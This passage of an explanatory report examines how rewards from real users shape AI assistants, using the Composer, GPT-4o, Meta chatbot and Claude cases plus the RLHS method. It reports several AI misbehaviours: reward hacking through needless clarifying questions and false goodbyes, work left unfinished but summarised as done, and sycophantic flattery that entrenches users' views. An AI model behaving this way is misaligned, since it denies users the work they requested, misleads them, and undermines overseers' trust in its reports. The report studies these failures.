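This is negative whenever p is below 2/3, so asking a question then has a higher expected reward. For example, an edit with a 60% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.2. Asking is rewarded more than that edit even if the request was perfectly clear and the assistant learns nothing from the answer.

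Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, as CollabLLM's designers did, and to avoid rushing into edits. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. They don't describe the quirk, but the toy reward can behave similarly. If the user's answers leave the chance of acceptance at 60%, each further question scores 0, while an edit scores −0.2 on average. They report that the rate of editing falls steeply if this is left unchecked.

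Unlike a broken tool call, a question asks the user for a reply, and that reply can make the task smaller without anyone arguing that it should be. For example, a developer might ask an assistant to switch her shop's payments to a new provider. The assistant asks whether to start with refunds, subscriptions or one-off purchases. She hadn't planned to do them separately, but she has to answer, so she picks one-off purchases, which happen to be the easiest. The assistant makes that edit and she accepts it. She then does the subscriptions herself, or leaves them for another week.

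Jackson and colleagues report what Composer did, but not whether users answered its questions, rephrased their requests or gave up, or whether anyone's project turned out differently, or worse, as a result. Some users almost certainly encountered the habit, because the training conversations came from released versions. The episode shows that rewards from real users can teach an assistant to avoid work in a way that pushes decisions back to them.

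### Putting a price on questions

Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. It has not published the new formula, but other researchers have tried charging for questions. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant on questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The reward for a conversation is

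accuracy − α × number of clarifying questions − β × number of words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, so asking is worthwhile only if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. The assistant sees α and β before it chooses whether to answer directly, cover several meanings or ask. After training with a simulated user, it adapted its choice to α and β, including values it had not seen in training. Models given only instructions and examples failed to adapt.

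The same idea would discourage stalling in the toy version of Composer. Suppose each question subtracts 0.5 from the assistant's score, and the assistant is also scored on the edit that follows. If an edit has a 60% chance of being accepted, asking a question first raises the assistant's expected score only if the answer lifts that chance above about 77%.

But the developer's answer about payments could raise the chance to 95%, because it replaces a hard edit with an easy one. Asking would then earn 0.35 (0.85 for the edit minus 0.5 for the question), compared with −0.2 for attempting what she had requested. The penalty for asking is the same whether the answer makes the request clearer or easier. Berant and colleagues avoid this problem as CollabLLM's task score does, by comparing the result with a fixed correct answer. A company training on its customers' responses has no such answer.

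### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects responses and turns them into rewards. They also argue that it is harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition.

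That last point is true, but the reward didn't meet the condition in either of their examples. Users presumably disliked broken tool calls and needless questions, yet the training kept reinforcing both. Staff corrected the needless questions after they saw a separate statistic, the editing rate, falling. Real use helped by supplying that statistic, but somebody still had to choose it and look at it.

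Unfinished work that looks finished can be much harder for a user to spot than a needless question. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, described many cases of such work. Its author had mostly used Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long and difficult projects with little supervision.

In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to allow interruptions at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones, and nobody could interrupt it. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described keeping the old functions as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When the author asked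 directly whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it hadn't.

The skipped parts tended to be the harder ones, where a gap wasn't immediately obvious. Redwood Research also describes AI reviewers that were partly misled by the write-ups of the models they were checking, occasionally even when the instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. So replacing a busy user with a judge model might not solve the problem.

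The toy reward shows why this matters for Cursor's argument. Suppose users accept an incomplete edit unless they notice what is missing. The edit then earns more reward on average than a question that carries no penalty, as long as users notice less than one time in three. If a developer penalizes questions and the assistant still can't do the hard part, an edit that hides the gap has an even larger advantage over asking.

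The author guesses that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded the models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning it. Both the explanation and the experience behind it are one person's, and they concern Anthropic's models, not Composer. The author often couldn't tell a misaligned habit from a lack of skill, and expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with an assistant on ordinary tasks. The author also sees about a 70% chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, but expects similar ones to persist where even experts struggle to check the results. The post shows that an experienced user who is looking for problems can miss them at first, while Cursor's argument depends on users catching them. It doesn't show that training on users' responses produces disguised failures.

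Some of Composer's other rewards address unfinished work directly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them undone. This should encourage the model to finish the steps it writes down, although it could avoid the penalty by writing a shorter list.

Another of its penalties could have the opposite effect. Redwood Research suggests that charging for length may be one reason models stop early, and Composer 2 has such a charge. It grows with the amount of text, tool calls and turns, but more slowly as the work gets longer:

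penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x measures the effort, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, the next 5 add another 2, and the next 7 add another 2. Cursor aims to make the model quick on easy requests while letting it think longer about hard ones. On a long task, stopping early reduces the penalty less than it would if every unit added the same amount, but it still reduces it.

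Users may also check less carefully as the amount of code grows. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports figures from GitHub, the largest site for sharing and storing code, on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that somebody can review before accepting. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. About 87% of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, so each often has more to check. Cursor's measure doesn't distinguish edits that survive because they are good from edits that survive because nobody had time to read them.

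### Longer tasks

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user every few hours or less often, so they are adapting the training. The feedback will be rarer, but they expect it to be clearer because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

This could catch some failures that short feedback misses. A user who tries out a whole converted program is more likely to discover that the interruptions don't work than one who glances at a single new function. But over several hours the assistant also makes more choices that the user never sees, such as which parts to leave out and what to assume when the request is vague.

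Composer 2 already learns from long chains of work in simulation. When a task involves more text than the model can handle at once, it writes a summary and continues from it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that the final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. If Cursor combined this with rewards from real users, an early decision to narrow the task would get full credit when the user accepted the result hours later. This would be like setting γ to 1 in the earlier formula for delayed rewards.

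Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Such a version could usefully learn a team's coding conventions, but it could also learn which omissions the team's reviewers rarely catch.

### Languages and libraries

An agent that starts a project on its own may choose the programming language and the libraries (packages of ready-made code). These choices can last for years, because changing them later means rewriting much of the program. They could also affect an outcome reward. Suppose users accept 85% of an assistant's edits in TypeScript, which is widely used for websites, and 70% in Rust, which is suited to fast, reliable software. Under the toy reward, edits then earn an average of 0.55 in TypeScript and 0.10 in Rust. Training might favour TypeScript even for projects that would be better in Rust.

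Language models have strong habits when choosing a programming language. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without naming a language, they asked for the initial code for five kinds of project where Python is a poor choice because it runs slowly, such as a trading platform that has to react very fast. They collected 100 responses from each model for each project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust.

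The models usually didn't follow their own advice either. When the researchers asked them to rank languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. A user who asks only for code may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks for advice, and may not know that there was a choice.

Twist and colleagues tested the models' choice of libraries on 525 smaller Python tasks. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, a popular package for numerical work, the reference solution didn't use it. In the main version of the test, the researchers told the models to use an external library, which might have encouraged this, but other wordings gave similar results. The models also preferred older packages. In the project to build a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer alternative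 that was gaining users' interest much faster.

None of this shows that outcome rewards taught the models to steer anyone. The models are old, and the study didn't compare any of them before and after reinforcement learning. They may simply have seen a lot of Python and NumPy in their training text. Twist and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because Python has not historically been GitHub's most used language. They suspect that developers favoured Python when selecting the text or in later training. That later training could include outcome rewards, but it could equally mean copying example answers. Familiar tools also benefit users, for example by making code easier to read and more likely to run.

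Agents working in existing projects appear to use a wider range of libraries. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025), two of the same researchers examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents, including Cursor's. The agents used 3,988 different external libraries, whereas each model in the earlier study used fewer than 40 on the smaller tasks. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new library to a project's list of requirements.

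This is some evidence that agents don't strongly favour a few libraries, but much of the variety may come from the projects themselves. The pull requests came from 1,832 established projects, most of which had presumably settled on their main libraries before an agent worked on them. Twist and Zhang also suggest that agents may add few libraries because they have trouble installing them. Agents have the most freedom to choose libraries in new projects, where the earlier study's results are more relevant.

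Programmers' choices of language have been changing too. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), found that TypeScript became the most used language on the site for the first time in August 2025. Its number of contributors had grown by 66% in a year, to about 42,000 more than Python's. The report links the rise partly to AI tools, but describes its data on AI and developer activity as observational. Another reason it gives is that nearly every major framework for building websites now sets up new projects in TypeScript by default.

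GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* makes a firmer claim, proposing a "convenience loop". In TypeScript, a programmer can declare that a variable holds text, which rules out any operation that doesn't work on text. Such constraints help an AI tool write correct code. The programmer remembers that the work went smoothly and chooses the same language next time.

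If this explanation is right, assistants are influencing what programmers choose, and the change would probably raise a reward based on accepted edits. But training needn't have taught the assistant to recommend anything, because programmers would be responding to how well the tool works. The earlier experiments also fit poorly with the idea that the models' own habits drove the change. TypeScript barely appeared in the projects Twist and colleagues requested. The models mostly chose Python and JavaScript, though newer models may have different habits.

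Cursor could test for learned steering more directly because it produces so many versions of one model. It could give the same open-ended project requests to versions from before and after training on users' responses, and compare the languages and libraries they choose. If the later versions more often chose tools with higher acceptance rates, even where another tool suited the project better, that would suggest the reward had influenced the choice. Cursor would then need to check whether users accepted these choices and were still happy with them when they had to maintain the code.

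## Chat assistants in ordinary use: approval, return visits and reliance

Cursor can check whether an edit stays in a project. When a chat assistant advises someone on a quarrel with her sister, the company has no similar check and must use signs such as whether she pressed an approval button or came back the next day. OpenAI and Meta have both described training on users' approval, and both found that it encouraged habits they didn't want. Neither reported whether the training made users rely more on the assistant. The best evidence on reliance comes from a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and from experiments on flattery.

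### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

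OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, such as better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

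An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals that favour agreement give them 0.4 and 0.8. Two separate changes each move 20% of the total weight from the main reward to such signals. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.64 to 0.56, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.62 to 0.58, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong.

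OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post compares versions trained with and without the thumbs ratings. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the flattery, but how much is unknown. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that this happened generally.

Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

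OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to the process. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials went well, and to let some volunteers try certain models earlier. In the first post, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Return visits and the choice of a version

A longer-term measure might have prevented the mistake, depending on what it measured. A November 2025 New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that engineers made many candidates for the April update and tried the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety with real users. According to four employees, the version known internally as HH did best on return visits, and users also preferred its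 replies.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway. HH had done better on daily return visits as well as thumbs ratings, so a company that replaced thumbs ratings with return visits, a measure that covers more than a single reply, could have made the same choice. Daily returns during a short trial are a poor guide to long-term satisfaction, because people can return often to something they later wish they had used less.

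Restoring the previous version did not remove the problem entirely. That version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. The reward OpenAI added in April cannot explain flattery in the March model. Thumbs ratings may still have influenced that model in another way, because OpenAI describes them as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

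The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The harm around such conversations can be serious, but it's unclear how much of it came from training on approval, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared with a version trained differently.

Return visits remained important to OpenAI after the update. The company made a less validating model, GPT-5, the default in August 2025. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI looks at return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That interpretation is reasonable, but people may also return to an assistant because it flatters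 them.

### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Meta ran a cleaner test of training on approval, because it compared versions that differed only in how much approval counted. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured approval by Love reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. About one reply in a thousand got a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict from the conversation so far whether a reply would get one, using a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts.

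They first checked that the model's predictions matched real behaviour. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts during live trials. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

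| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With the 28% increase, about 128 replies in 100,000 got a heart, up from 100. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The clearest change the researchers noticed when they read the replies was a more cheerful tone.

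The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

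The assistant trained on affection ended conversations early, although one might expect such training to keep people talking. Chai Research's filter, which used signals of engagement, made conversations longer. Each system learned whatever behavior tended to accompany its reward. The early goodbyes are also consistent with a short horizon, because the chatbot was rewarded for the heart and lost nothing if the conversation then ended.

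Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to return visits. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds. But people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so a chatbot that gets more hearts by saying goodbye won't necessarily keep more users. The live trial could have tested this, but the researchers don't report data on return visits for the three versions.

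They suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. That should discourage the assistant from answering a greeting with a goodbye, though they have not tested it. It would do less to discourage replies that help in the moment but also encourage the user to let the assistant make the next decision, because the helpfulness score covers only one reply at a time.

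### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Finding that kind of effect requires looking at what users do in whole conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. In a privacy-preserving system, one model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. The researchers then worked from the ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

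The researchers studied disempowerment, which they define as holding less accurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values. A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They also rated four amplifying factors, which are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely.

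The table gives the rates of severe cases from the summary of the study that Anthropic published.

| Category | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Disempowerment potential** | | |
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
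| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| **Amplifying factors** | | |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or has severely impaired judgement | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of identity is bound up with the assistant | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user cannot get through the day without the assistant | 1 in 2,500 |
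| Authority | The user submits to the assistant as a master or divine being | 1 in 3,900 |

A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs if its rate matched Claude's. Milder cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of disempowerment potential.

The results varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with around 5% of those about health or society and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for some 40% of all conversations.

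In some conversations the researchers found signs that the potential had become real. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and, for example, acted on it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Typically, a user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then came back regretting it, in some cases writing that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are underestimates, because most people who regret taking advice have no reason to come back and tell the assistant.

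The rates for severe cases are also rough because the model may have misjudged severity. On a four-level scale, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but a model could meet that standard while rating many moderate cases as severe. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that the researchers would have wanted to keep. They recommend treating the results as a broad picture rather than exact measurements.

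### What the study counts as reliance

In the study's cases of severe reliance, some users asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of conversations with at least moderate reliance involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Other users had therapists, friends or family but dismissed their help as inadequate.

The tenant who stopped writing his own letters would probably not appear in these figures, because he functions well and drafting a letter to a landlord is an ordinary request. Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where they want. By that standard, it matters whether the tenant can still judge if a letter expresses what he means. The rate of 1 in 2,500 therefore doesn't measure how many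 people now depend on an assistant for things they used to do themselves.

In the worrying conversations, users usually asked Claude whether they were wrong, what they should do or exactly what to write, and they seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic concludes that these users were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude complied without pushing them in a particular direction. This matters for steering because an assistant can comply with a request without changing what the user wants.

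But the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. Suppose a woman has asked Claude every day for two months to write replies to her boyfriend. She may have learned to ask during earlier conversations, perhaps because Claude ended each one by offering to write the next message. Today's transcript would show only that she asked. Researchers would have to follow the same person over time to detect a change like that.

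### Approval, regret and the preference model

Sharma and colleagues also examined a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether that potential concerned users' beliefs, value judgements or actions.

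However, approval fell well below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. This is partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and a higher approval rate doesn't prove that users liked the disempowering part. Someone who talks to Claude about a breakup may be grateful for the company and might have rated a more careful reply just as highly. The researchers had no ratings of alternative replies to the same message.

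They did test what a reward model would choose among alternatives. Theirs, which they call a preference model, was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The test had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 that most reliably produced one.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which of them supported disempowerment.
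3. The researchers drew samples of different sizes from these replies and took the one that the preference model ranked highest in each sample.

The preference model has more influence when it chooses from more replies. Suppose half of all replies to a message are disempowering, and the model picks the highest-scoring of eight. If its scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the chosen reply is disempowering half the time. If it always scores disempowering replies lower than others, that falls to 0.4%, because all eight would have to be disempowering. If it always scores them higher, the figure is 99.6%.

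The actual preference model behaved much more like the indifferent one. Choosing from larger samples did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes scores a disempowering reply higher than an available alternative but does not strongly favor such replies. It also did not reliably discourage them.

This is a milder result than the thumbs ratings might have suggested. Training an assistant directly on those ratings could push it further towards disempowerment than training it on this preference model would, but the researchers did neither. The test was also limited by its artificial prompts and by a judge that sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, which could have hidden a modest preference. Sharma and colleagues suggest making empowerment part of the reward, which is the idea behind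 a training method called Empower.

### Flattery and the wish to return

An experiment can separate the effect of a reply from differences between the people who asked for it, which ratings from ordinary use can't do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned people to an assistant that took their side or to one that didn't.

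The researchers first measured how often 11 commercial and open models took the user's side. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had decided that the writer behaved badly in every case, but the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

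Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read one reply. In the third, 800 people talked with an assistant for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
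| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people already knew the other person and had their own view of what had happened. Even then, the effects were still clear after one conversation. A warmer, more human style made no significant difference to either measure, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a person instead of an AI system.

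Participants also preferred the assistant that took their side. They rated its replies 9 to 15% better and trusted it more. They also said they were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions, both in the first experiment and in the conversations about real conflicts. If people act as they say they will, choosing between versions of an assistant by how often users return will tend to favour flattery.

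Cheng and colleagues asked people after a single session whether they intended to come back, but did not check whether anyone did, so they did not observe the "dependence" mentioned in their title. The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the other assistant disapproved of what the participant had done. An assistant that helped people think through the conflict without giving a verdict might have been nearly as popular. The researchers had difficulty including a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

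The result for willingness to repair the relationship matters more for judging harm, because the lack of an apology also affects the other person in the conflict, who doesn't rate the conversation. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those with the critical assistant apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one. A reward based on the user's approval would be higher for the flattering conversation, even if the user lost a friend as a result.

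### Three explanations for growing reliance

In the sample of rated conversations with Claude, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Amplifying factors, including reliance, also became more common. All the rates stayed below 10%. If people are handing more of their decisions to assistants, training may have produced assistants that encourage it, users may want it, or assistants may have become useful enough to justify it.

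The timing gives some support to the training explanation, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise. But the increase continued gradually over several months, whereas a change caused by the new models alone should have appeared at once. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training made Claude steadily more eager to please. And even a sudden jump wouldn't have shown that outcome rewards were the cause, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

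A change in users could produce the same trend. Personal subjects became more common in the sample, though disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in an assistant, or the people who rate conversations may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people give a thumbs-down for broken code, so personal conversations make up more of the sample. In that case, the sample could show the same trend without any change in how much people rely on Claude.

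The best evidence that users want this kind of relationship is how some of them reacted when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. They complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. But they had spent months with a model that flattered them, so their complaints can't show whether GPT-4o changed what they wanted or they had wanted this all along.

Research on harm makes it easy to underestimate how useful chat assistants are. Most of the conversations in the Claude study had no disempowerment potential, and someone who gets clear answers about a tax form has a good reason to come back. But heavy use doesn't prove that people benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may harm people,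 or people who are already struggling may use it more.

These explanations can also reinforce each other. If users want an assistant to decide for them, they approve when it does, and training on their approval makes the next version do so more often. Telling the explanations apart would require data from comparisons that companies could run but have not published.

To separate the effects of training from changes in its users, a company could keep an old version running for a random group of new users. Suppose users hand over a personal decision in 2% of conversations one year and 3% the next. If new users who get the old version in the second year do so in 2.8%, then 0.8 percentage points of the rise come from changes in people or their circumstances, and only 0.2 from the new version. The company could attribute that effect to a particular reward only if the versions differed in that reward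 alone, as Meta's three did. Meta's trial could have tested for reliance with just a few extra measurements, such as how often people asked the chatbot to decide for them and whether they still asked anyone else.

Opening messages from new users show what people ask for before an assistant has had a chance to influence them. A company could also let people choose in advance between an assistant that gives verdicts and one that helps them reach their own, then ask again after a few months. If people choose verdicts when they are calm and still prefer them after living with the results, it is hard to argue that the assistant has imposed its own way of working.

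**Usefulness.** Researchers would need to measure results outside the conversation, with and without the assistant. They could compare how soon the landlord makes repairs, and ask the tenant to write one letter alone at the start and another a year later. If the assistant's letters get repairs done sooner, the tenant has a good reason to keep using it, even if his own writing gets worse. If they work no better than his own did, and he now finds it hard to write a letter himself, usefulness doesn't explain why he keeps coming back.

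## RLHS: judging advice after its consequences are seen

A shopper who asks an assistant which television to buy can tell right away whether she enjoyed the conversation, but she won't know whether the advice was good until she has the television at home. If she rates the assistant at the end of the chat, her rating depends partly on how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant's replies have shaped that expectation.

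*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators rate an assistant after seeing the consequences of its advice. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Real consequences can take months, and bad advice can hurt people, so a language model simulates what the user decides after each conversation and how the decision turns out. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating, which is called hindsight feedback. The rest of the training works as in RLHF.

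### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues separate three things that affect how much a piece of advice is worth: the facts of the situation (s), the user's state of mind after the conversation (z) and what the user wants (θ). EU(s, z; θ) is the benefit the user can expect from what they do next, given all three. The two kinds of rating then correspond to two averages:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

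hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

In the first, b stands for the user's beliefs about the facts, which depend on z and therefore on what the assistant told them. In the second, P stands for the predictions of the world model, which simulates outcomes, and w stands for the information it uses. If the developers keep the conversation out of w, the assistant's claims cannot change those predictions.

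Suppose a customer needs a television with a very high-resolution 8K screen. One television doesn't list its resolution, and 20% of similar ones have 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. An assistant that makes the customer 95% sure it has 8K brings the foresight value of buying it to 0.90 (0.95 − 0.05). A more emphatic assistant that makes them 99% sure brings it to 0.98. The hindsight value is −0.60 (0.20 − 0.80) in both cases, so an assistant judged on hindsight value gains nothing by being more emphatic.

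The conversation still affects the hindsight value through z, because the customer's state of mind influences what they buy. The assistant can therefore raise this value by leading the customer to a better television, but not by making the same television sound better. In practice, however, the evaluator sees the conversation as well as the outcome and may still give the assistant some credit for charm.

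### Three televisions and a hidden table

Liang and colleagues ran their main experiments in a simulated online shop. In each conversation, the customer chooses between three products of the same kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. Each product has a price and eight other features, some of which may be unspecified. Only the assistant can see the table of these details, although in some versions the customer can see the prices.

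The customer has one absolute requirement and would like to pay as little as possible. A score called true utility measures how well they do:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid.

In one conversation, the user needs an 8K television. Option A has 8K and costs $1,860. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't specified. Option C has 8K and costs $1,438. C is the cheapest television known to be suitable, so it scores 1, and A scores 0.77 (1,438 ÷ 1,860). B scores −1 if it turns out not to have 8K.

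After training on immediate feedback, the assistant correctly tells the customer that A and C have 8K, but then recommends B as the cheapest option with 8K. The customer buys B. After training on hindsight feedback, the assistant recommends C. In another conversation, none of the three televisions has 8K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claims that two of them do, while the one trained on hindsight feedback says that none do.

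The training compares pairs of conversations. The same simulated customer visits two shops, talks to the chatbot in each and says which service they preferred. A customer who chooses before the television arrives will probably prefer a shop that claims to have an 8K television for $1,010 over one that asks for $1,438. The more honest shop has the advantage if the customer first learns whether their purchase has 8K. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes, and smaller Llama models learned to be the assistant from 10,000 of these comparisons. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of real people in all ten scenarios.

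### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with both scores on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers trained the model with two methods, PPO and DPO. In PPO, the model generates new replies throughout training and learns from a reward model's scores, while in DPO it learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
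|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

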